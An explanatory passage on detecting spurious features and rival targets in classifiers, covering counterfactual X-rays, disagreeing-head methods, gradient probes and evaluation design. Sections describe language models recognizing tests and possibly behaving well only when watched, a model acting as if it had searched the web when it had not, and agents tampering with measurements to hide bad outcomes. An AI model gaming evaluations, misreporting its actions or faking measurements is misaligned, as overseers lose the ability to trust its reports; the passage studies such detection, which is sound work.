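Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained a generator to change one attribute of an X-ray while preserving the patient's anatomy. They used it to test classifiers that detect effusion (fluid around the lungs). The rival cue was the view, which is whether the rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Hospitals often X-ray very sick patients lying down, which requires a different view, so view and disease can become associated.

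The researchers made ten training collections in which the view predicted effusion to different degrees, trained classifiers on each, and then switched the view in the test images. The switch changed 11 per cent of predictions with the least biased collection and 47 per cent with the most biased. On the original images, the classifiers' AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The lower values might have alerted someone to a problem, but they would not have shown that the view was responsible.

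Edited images may themselves be unrepresentative. A generator can leave traces that affect the classifier, or change more than the tester intended. In one of the researchers' checks, a separate classifier gave the original effusion label in only 73 per cent of cases after the view was changed. Some of this disagreement came from that classifier's own mistakes, but some edits may have changed the signs of disease. The 47 per cent is therefore only an estimate of the share of predictions that depended on the view.

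A control in the study addresses part of the objection. The researchers also flipped the original images, shifted them slightly or changed their colours, all of which preserved the view. These changes affected about the same share of predictions at every level of bias, so the biased classifiers had not simply become more sensitive to any alteration. Because the same generator edited the images for every classifier, its traces alone would not easily explain why the effect grew with the bias.

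Staged photographs have a similar weakness, since someone who puts a cow on a beach may also choose an unusual angle or time of day. Testers can guard against this by including some natural cases in each separating cell. Even 20 or 30 can show whether a large effect in edited images also appears in real ones.

### When developers train on the test

Cases that separate the intended target from a rival also work well as training examples, as with the small share of levels where the coin was moved. But once developers have trained on a test, they can no longer tell from a good score whether the system learned the intended target or only how to handle cases of that kind. The same problem arose when Anthropic trained on situations close to its evaluation.

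Xing and colleagues used edited X-rays both to correct their classifiers and to test them. A classifier could have passed such a test by learning to agree with the generator's edits, so they made the training images with one version of the generator and the test images with another. At the strongest level of bias, changing the view altered 59.3 per cent of an uncorrected classifier's predictions, compared with 11.5 per cent after training that included edited images. The two versions of the generator have much in common, however, so real X-rays with the rare combinations would be stronger evidence.

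Passing a test is also weaker evidence if developers test several copies of a system and release one that passes, even if they never train on the test. Suppose every copy fails in 5 per cent of separating cases. A given copy has a $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7 per cent, chance of passing 50 such cases. If a developer tests 20 copies, there is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one passes them all. The developer could release that copy with a perfect score, although it is no better than the others.

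One remedy is to use some separating cases for training or selection and keep others sealed until the system is final. The sealed cases should also come from a different source or method. For example, if the hospital trains on X-rays with the drain erased, it should test on X-rays from patients who never had one. If the system fails and the developers change it in response, they need new sealed cases for the next test.

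### Models that recognize a test

A capable language model may have learned "behave well during tests" instead of "behave well". A test that the model recognizes as a test cannot separate these targets, because both lead to good behaviour on it.

Models can now recognize many tests easily. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The format often gave a test away, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file with a name like "solution". *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which the best AUC for telling tests from real use was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for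 agent tasks.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* reports that models that do not reason in writing mention being tested less than 1 per cent of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and deployment prompts. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

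A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave differently as a result, and the test may still be representative. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the artificial environment. If users give the model the same odd task in deployment, it will cause the same suspicion there, so the test is still representative. To distinguish the two kinds of suspicion, the institute compares its tests with records of its own staff using a coding agent.

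Developers can also make tests more realistic by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take past conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. In these replayed conversations, the rates of three signs of test recognition were all within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar comparison for a new model, which mentioned being in a test about as often on most safety tests as on deployment prompts. The exception was tests designed to trick the model into breaking its rules, where the developers expected more such remarks.

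Replayed conversations also predicted some changes in behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues compared them with tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Of 13 changes in the rate of forbidden content by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the right direction for 12 and the other tests for 7. But for GPT-5.4, forecasts from replayed conversations were no better on average than assuming that each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

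The largest forecasting error concerned how often a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not accurately reproduce the model's working environment. For agents that use many tools, another model has to imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original code, past tool responses and other records, a separate model could no longer tell the imitations from real responses better than chance.

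Replaying typical conversations makes a test more realistic but adds few cases that distinguish the intended target from a rival. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to produce failures, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the heavier sampling. Developers who suspect a particular rival could select real conversations in which the rival and the intended target would lead to different replies. Such a test would still miss failures that depend on abilities or tools too new to appear in past conversations.

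## Finding rival targets that nobody listed

A hospital can test whether its classifier relies on chest drains because someone already suspects that it does. Nobody at the museum suspects that the type of pin matters, so they don't photograph butterflies on other pins to check. Predicting a target from a system's training history has the same limitation, since it also starts from a list of candidate features.

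To find a rival target that nobody listed, developers can train several classifiers that fit the same examples and see where their outputs differ, examine the features inside a trained model, or build a system that detects unfamiliar cases and refers them to a person.

### Training classifiers to disagree

In 2022 Lee and colleagues turned their example of the cow in the desert into a training method, DivDis (for "diversify and disambiguate"). One network has two or more *heads*, small classifiers that share the network's features but give separate answers. All the heads learn from the labelled source examples. They also receive unlabelled deployment cases, on which training pushes their answers apart. With $f_i$ for head $i$, training minimizes

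$$
\sum_i L_{\text{class}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i),
$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two added terms.

The term $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps every head accurate on the source examples. The term $L_{\text{MI}}$ is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}_j$ on the unlabelled cases, or how much one answer reveals about the other:

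$$
L_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big).
$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the distribution of the heads' pairs of answers with the distribution those pairs would have if the heads answered independently.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because one head could reverse all of another's answers and still depend on the same feature. Suppose the museum has 400 unlabelled photographs, split evenly between the two species and between the two card colours. One head sorts them by wings.

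| What the other head does | Photographs on which the heads disagree | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts by wings | 0 | 1 |
| Sorts by wings and reverses the answer | 400 | 1 |
| Sorts by card; all four combinations equally common | 200 | 0 |
| Sorts by card; old pairing in 320 photographs | 80 | 0.28 |

The regularizer, $L_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y))$, keeps each head's mixture of answers on the unlabelled cases close to an expected mixture $p(y)$, usually that of the training labels. Without it, a head could fit the examples and answer "A" to everything else. It also penalizes some odder rules that fit the museum's collection. If all four combinations are equally common, the rule "A only if the wings are banded and the card is blue" labels a quarter of the photographs A, whereas half of the training labels are A.

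To choose a head, Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled cases by how much the heads' answers differ, label the top cases and keep the head that gets the most right. They usually used 16 labels, although one was enough for images that joined a digit to a car or truck. Labelling cases at random is wasteful when few of them separate the targets. If one case in 100 separates them, a developer needs 299 random labels for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such case.

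In the main tests, the researchers removed every exception from standard datasets, so that a misleading feature predicted all the training labels. The entries are *worst-group accuracy* in per cent, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and misleading feature where the classifier does worst, such as landbirds on water.

| Task and misleading feature | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
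| Waterbird or landbird; background | 7.0 | 82.4 |
| Open mouth in a face; lipstick | 57.0 | 85.6 |
| Attractive face; smile | 41.1 | 68.5 |
| Relation between two sentences; negation words | 22.8 | 71.5 |

The better of two separately trained networks, chosen in the same way, reached only 36.0 per cent on the birds. Choosing among ordinary networks therefore does little, because most of them learn the same easy feature. DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that retrained on 128 labelled deployment cases.

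Results on real medical images were more mixed. On tissue images from a hospital not in the labelled data, DivDis identified tumours with 90.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. For collapsed lungs without a chest drain, it raised the AUC only from 0.717 to 0.737. The AUC for lungs with a drain stayed at about 0.90, so most of the gap between treated and untreated patients remained.

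### What the unlabelled cases must contain

The HappyFaces benchmark, from the company Aligned AI, measures how rare the separating cases can be before such methods fail. In its labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". Some unlabelled images instead pair a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY", and the *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled images that do. A method has to produce one classifier for the words and another for the expressions, without being told which unlabelled images are mismatched.

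The score averages the two classifiers' accuracy on equal numbers of all four combinations. If both classifiers read the word, they score 75 per cent, because one gets every word right and the other gets half the expressions right. Only scores above that show progress. When Aligned AI released the benchmark, its own method had the best result, 92.5 per cent at a mix rate of 10 per cent. DivDis worked best at a mix rate near 50 per cent.

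The butterfly table shows why DivDis has this preference. When 320 of the 400 photographs repeat the old pairing, the wing head and the card head still share 0.28 bits of mutual information, which DivDis penalizes. Training can reduce the penalty by making one head disagree with the other more often, but this pulls that head away from its feature.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed this independently in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They compared DivDis with D-BAT, a related method that rewards disagreement on every unlabelled case. On the images of digits joined to vehicles, DivDis did best when half the unlabelled cases separated the two features, and D-BAT did best when all of them did. Moving away from its best share lowered either method's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. As the share of separating cases approached zero,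 accuracy on new combinations fell to chance.

Adjusting the penalty cannot fix that last failure. If every unlabelled butterfly has the same pairing as the museum's, the wing head and the card head never disagree, so any disagreement that training produces must be about something else. A similar limit applies to methods that search several training environments for features that predict the label in all of them. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), if the misleading association does not vary between environments, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. A few diverse environments can therefore be more informative than many similar ones.

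A newer method, ACE, is less sensitive to the exact share of separating cases. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, developed it for *concept extrapolation*, the problem of extending a human concept from labelled source examples to unlabelled deployment cases where it no longer coincides with other concepts. The user states a minimum mix rate. Training then makes two heads disagree confidently on that many cases and applies no such pressure to the rest:

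$$
L_{\text{ACE}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{AB}} \big[\ell_1(A \mid x) + \ell_2(B \mid x)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{BA}} \big[\ell_1(B \mid x) + \ell_2(A \mid x)\big].
$$

$T_{AB}$ contains the $k$ cases that the heads already come closest to labelling A and B respectively, and $T_{BA}$ contains the $k$ cases they come closest to labelling B and A. The heads' losses for the stated answers are $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. With 400 photographs and a minimum of 10 per cent, each set has 20 photographs.

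Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of concepts achieves the lowest possible loss under ACE whenever the stated minimum share of conflicting cases is not too high. For DivDis this holds only if the concepts are statistically independent on the unlabelled cases, and for D-BAT only if they always disagree on them. In tests on six image and text tasks, a version of ACE that assumed a minimum of 10 per cent did best when 10 per cent of the cases were in conflict. A version that assumed 50 per cent did best when at least half the cases were in conflict, and poorly when fewer were.

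Someone who doesn't know the mix rate can try several minimums and keep the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. The researchers tuned their criterion for "noticeably" knowing the test results, so it may not work as well elsewhere. Aligned AI, which employs two of the researchers, partly funded the work, and the method has a patent pending.

### Disagreement about the wrong things

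Even with plenty of separating cases, the heads may disagree for irrelevant reasons. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that a head can use any unrelated feature on the unlabelled cases as long as it still fits the labelled ones. For instance, one head might sort the museum's specimens by wings but field photographs by how dark they are.

Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone does not guarantee a useful classifier. For $N$ unlabelled cases, there can be $2N - 1$ classifiers that all fit the training examples, yet no two agree on more than half of the unlabelled cases and none is more accurate on them than guessing. For the museum's 400 photographs, there can be 799 such classifiers. The methods work in practice because networks tend to learn certain features, which sometimes include the intended one.

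The choice of pretrained network matters a great deal. When Benoit and colleagues tried DivDis with different networks on the bird task without exceptions, the second-best network reached a worst-group accuracy of only 49.4 per cent, even though they always selected the better head. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably identify a good network.

The best network also depended on the unlabelled data. D-BAT trains a classifier in the ordinary way, then looks for another that contradicts it. In one D-BAT experiment, where guessing would score 50 per cent, a plain feedforward network scored 89.2 per cent with one set of unlabelled images and a ResNet-18 scored 56.7. With another set, the feedforward network scored 55.4 and the ResNet-18 scored 77.0. Each network did well when the unlabelled images contradicted the rival target it tended to learn first.

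Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from using more than two heads. Lee and colleagues did find one in images made of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy for house numbers from 66.5 to 75.1 per cent, but for the hardest picture, a vehicle or other object, it rose only from 51.5 to 53.4 per cent. More heads can help when there are more easy features to find, but they do not make a neglected feature easy to learn.

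A person also has to work out what each head responds to. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, illustrate this with an old and probably untrue story about a military tank detector that had learned to detect the weather. They trained a classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and it sorted new photographs by brightness. Their method then used unlabelled photographs to produce another classifier. The two images on which the classifiers differed most were enough to show that one responded to brightness and the other to the tank. They gave no technical details or accuracy figures, so this is only an illustration.

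Some recent methods keep several candidates without choosing among them. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that adjust themselves during use by making their answers to unlabelled cases more confident. Five runs on blurred photographs ended with almost the same confidence, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent. Adjusting several copies in different directions and averaging their answers improved accuracy by about 1 to 4 points. An average may be more stable, but it does not show which target is right. If one classifier relies on the wings and another on the card, averaging their answers for a banded butterfly on white card gives no clear answer.

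*DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) searches for alternatives to a trained model without retraining it. The method adds small adjustable layers to the model and looks for settings that preserve its accuracy but change its individual answers. These variants can show a developer how much the examples leave undetermined, although a variant that answers differently is not necessarily a meaningful rival.

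### Following the corrections inside a model

A hospital that buys a finished classifier may be unable to retrain it, but if the hospital can read the classifier's internal activity, it can search for features that look suspicious when the classifier makes mistakes. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method for doing this with image classifiers. The method needs images with ordinary class labels, but no labels for the background or any other suspected feature.

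The method first breaks the model's activity into recurring parts, which the researchers call concepts. For each class, it takes the images that the model assigns to that class, cuts them into patches and records the activity that each patch produces in a late layer. It then approximates the table of activity $A$ as

$$
A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0,
$$

where each column of $W$ is a concept and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the concepts in one patch. Because no amount can be negative, a patch's activity is a sum of parts, such as a bit of feather and a bit of bamboo. The patches that activate a concept most strongly show people what it might represent.

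Next, the method examines the model's errors. Let $a$ be the internal activity for a misclassified image and $L$ the loss for its correct label. The *gradient probe* changes the activity, leaving the model's weights alone, in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss:

$$
a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L,
$$

where $d$ sets the size of the step. The researchers then check which concepts have appeared or disappeared.

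Take the class "landbird". A landbird that the model misses (a false negative) already has the features of a landbird, so if the correction adds vegetation, the model was probably relying on vegetation. A waterbird that the model calls a landbird (a false positive) lacks those features, and if the correction removes vegetation, that points the same way. A concept's suspicion score is the average of two rates:

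$$
S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}\big).
$$

$E_{\text{FN}}$ is the net share of false negatives in which the correction adds the concept, and $E_{\text{FP}}$ is the net share of false positives in which it removes the concept. For example, if the correction adds vegetation in 32 of 40 false negatives and removes it in 30 of 50 false positives, the score is $(0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7$. If it adds a wing pattern in 6 of the 40 and removes it in 5 of the 50, the score is 0.125. Vitry and colleagues treat any concept that scores above 0.55 as a suspect.

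They tested the suspect concepts by subtracting them from the model's internal activity during use, rescaling what was left and measuring accuracy again. As a control, they removed the same number of concepts at random. The misleading feature had agreed with the label in 95 per cent of the training images. The entries are percentages.

| Model and treatment | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
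|---|---|---|
| Birds, unaltered | 82.1 | 45.9 |
| Birds, suspects removed | 86.4 | 63.8 |
| Birds, random concepts removed | 84.8 | 43.7 |
| Blond hair, unaltered | 95.3 | 43.4 |
| Blond hair, suspects removed | 94.9 | 53.8 |
| Blond hair, random concepts removed | 94.1 | 45.4 |

The gain on the birds is good evidence that the suspect concepts affected the model's answers, since removing random concepts did not help the worst group. The comparison is weaker for hair colour because the random control varied a lot between runs. On coloured digits, removing the suspect concepts had mixed effects.

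The hair-colour model is also the closest this study comes to finding an unlisted rival. In its images, blond hair is known to be associated with gender, but the suspects were only weakly related to gender. Judging by their most typical patches, they seemed to relate to the length and shape of the hair. Removing the suspects still helped, so the model had apparently relied on something that the collection's standard labels did not describe, although hair length may partly stand in for gender.

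Gradient probes work only when the model makes mistakes. A classifier that relies on the card makes none when tested on more of the museum's own butterflies, so the card receives no score. The bird model could be examined because about one image in 20 broke the usual pairing. When errors are scarce, Vitry and colleagues recommend targeted tests or images from elsewhere, but those images need correct labels. The method can also miss a feature spread over the whole image, because it analyses patches.

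Another weakness of older methods for examining concepts is that someone has to name the concept first. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examined models that estimated bone age from images with a planted cue. These methods detected a tag or stripes when researchers looked for them, but struggled to detect blurring even then. When researchers tested only other concepts, they could not tell that a model relied on the planted cue.

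A pretrained model may help researchers find a rival target that nobody listed. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes that a spurious association is unexpected given the model's earlier training, where the two things were independent. Learning the association should therefore produce large changes during fine-tuning, which researchers can look for. This could reveal the link between butterfly species and card colour. It is less suited to waterbirds on water or cows on grass, because those pairings probably appeared many times in pretraining.

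There is less evidence from language models, but one experiment directly compares an internal test with disagreeing heads. The models predict whether several measurements will indicate that an outcome is good. The measurements are always right in the trusted examples, but in the others an agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. This makes "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements indicate a good outcome" separate targets.

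Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to two such tasks, using small language models with 350 million and about one billion parameters. They compared it with a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe learned to recognize when measurements contradicted one another, as they do after a failed attempt at tampering. It was the best at distinguishing real successes from faked ones, with AUCs of 0.985 and 0.961. ACE's AUC was within 0.01 of the probe's on one task and further below it on the other.

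ACE did not use the measurements from the untrusted cases, so it might still work against an agent whose tampering never leaves a contradiction. The probe needs some failed tampering attempts to learn from. Neither method had to discover the rival target, since the experimenters knew in advance that tampering was possible. Researchers had likewise already seen a language model's broad misalignment before they ended it by suppressing an internal component.

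### Recognizing an unfamiliar case and asking

Some cases that separate rival targets appear only after release. A system could then ask a person for help, if it recognizes which cases to ask about. Having a person label every case, as DAgger's expert does, would be far too much work for most systems in use.

The usual approach is to ask about the cases on which the system is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that this fails when a system has learned a shortcut feature, because its estimate of its own uncertainty depends on the same shortcut. A classifier that relies on the card may assign a 99 per cent probability that a banded butterfly on white card belongs to species B. The usual approach would then skip this case, even though asking about it would expose the mistake.

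Concept extrapolation offers a better trigger for asking a question. A system with both a wing classifier and a card classifier will detect their disagreement on this butterfly, however confident each classifier is. The answer identifies the butterfly and also indicates which classifier to use from then on. If the classifiers disagree on 2 per cent of 10,000 photographs a day, asking every time means 200 questions a day, but a few answers could resolve all the disagreements.

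People make mistakes, so asking more than once is worthwhile. If one of the two classifiers has the intended target and each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a single answer will pick the wrong classifier 10 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of five independent answers reduces this to 0.9 per cent.

Everything so far concerns classifiers with two clear candidates. In 2026, supporters of concept extrapolation made a broader argument about systems that have to apply human values in situations nobody has met before. They say that people handle such a situation by noticing that it does not fit, picking out the concepts that matter and weighing those concepts to reach a verdict. They argue that current language models are good at the weighing but cannot reliably do the first two steps. Values make the problem harder because a wrong prediction about the world eventually conflicts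 with observation, whereas no measurement shows that a system has extended "harm" or "consent" wrongly.

One example adapts the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes produces a plucked chicken. Claude Fable 5 was given a version in which someone grabs a "fellow" by the neck and denies that he is human on the grounds that he is small, pale and a bit stupid. The model recognized the allusion to Plato but concluded that the fellow was human without checking whether he might be a chicken.

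Critics replied that the example tests something else, because the model had only a few words, chosen to mislead it, while anyone standing in the room would see a chicken. A system that could also see the scene might not make the error. The supporters agreed that better scene descriptions would solve this case, but expected them to fail in other unfamiliar situations. They added that people who suspect a description is misleading ask for more details, which the model did not do.

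Another critic thought that pretrained models generalize less well than people, but that the gap is smaller than many suppose. The critic proposed household robots as a fairer test than most benchmarks. Both sides agreed that skill in new situations does not guarantee that a system will pursue the right values there. When asked how anyone could verify that a system would pursue the right values, the supporters pointed to a future theory of generalization that would allow testing and partial proof, but this is still a research plan without results.

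One model's failure on one prompt is weak evidence of a missing ability. A better test would count how often a system asks for clarification on separating cases and on ordinary ones, using kinds of ambiguity absent from its training. Systems that always ask or never ask would both fail.

Asking also depends on people being able and willing to answer. An engineer who misses subtle faults in code cannot settle whether a system should judge the code or imitate the engineer. Users may also tell a system to stop asking, as they did in the experiments on agents with memory.

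### Which approach fits which situation

| Approach | What it needs | When it can miss a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing heads | Unlabelled deployment cases, a few labels and the ability to train a model | No unlabelled case separates the targets, or the heads differ over something irrelevant |
| Gradient probes | Access to internal activity, and labelled cases that the model gets wrong | The labelled cases repeat the misleading pairing, or the feature is spread over the whole image |
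| Asking during use | A way to recognize unfamiliar cases, and someone who can answer in time | The system is confident and wrong, or the person cannot judge the case |

The museum could start with disagreeing heads, since it has many field photographs but few labels. A hospital with a finished classifier already has diagnoses to use as labels, so it could use gradient probes if the supplier gives it access to the classifier's internal activity. A household robot will meet objects and requests that were not in any data collected beforehand, so it needs a way to ask about them. It must also be able to wait safely for the answer, which a car about to brake cannot do.

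These approaches can be combined. Developers can keep disagreeing heads running after release and use their disagreements to decide when to ask. Once any of these searches finds a suspect feature, such as the type of pin, the museum can photograph both species on both types of pin and measure how much the classifier depends on pin type.
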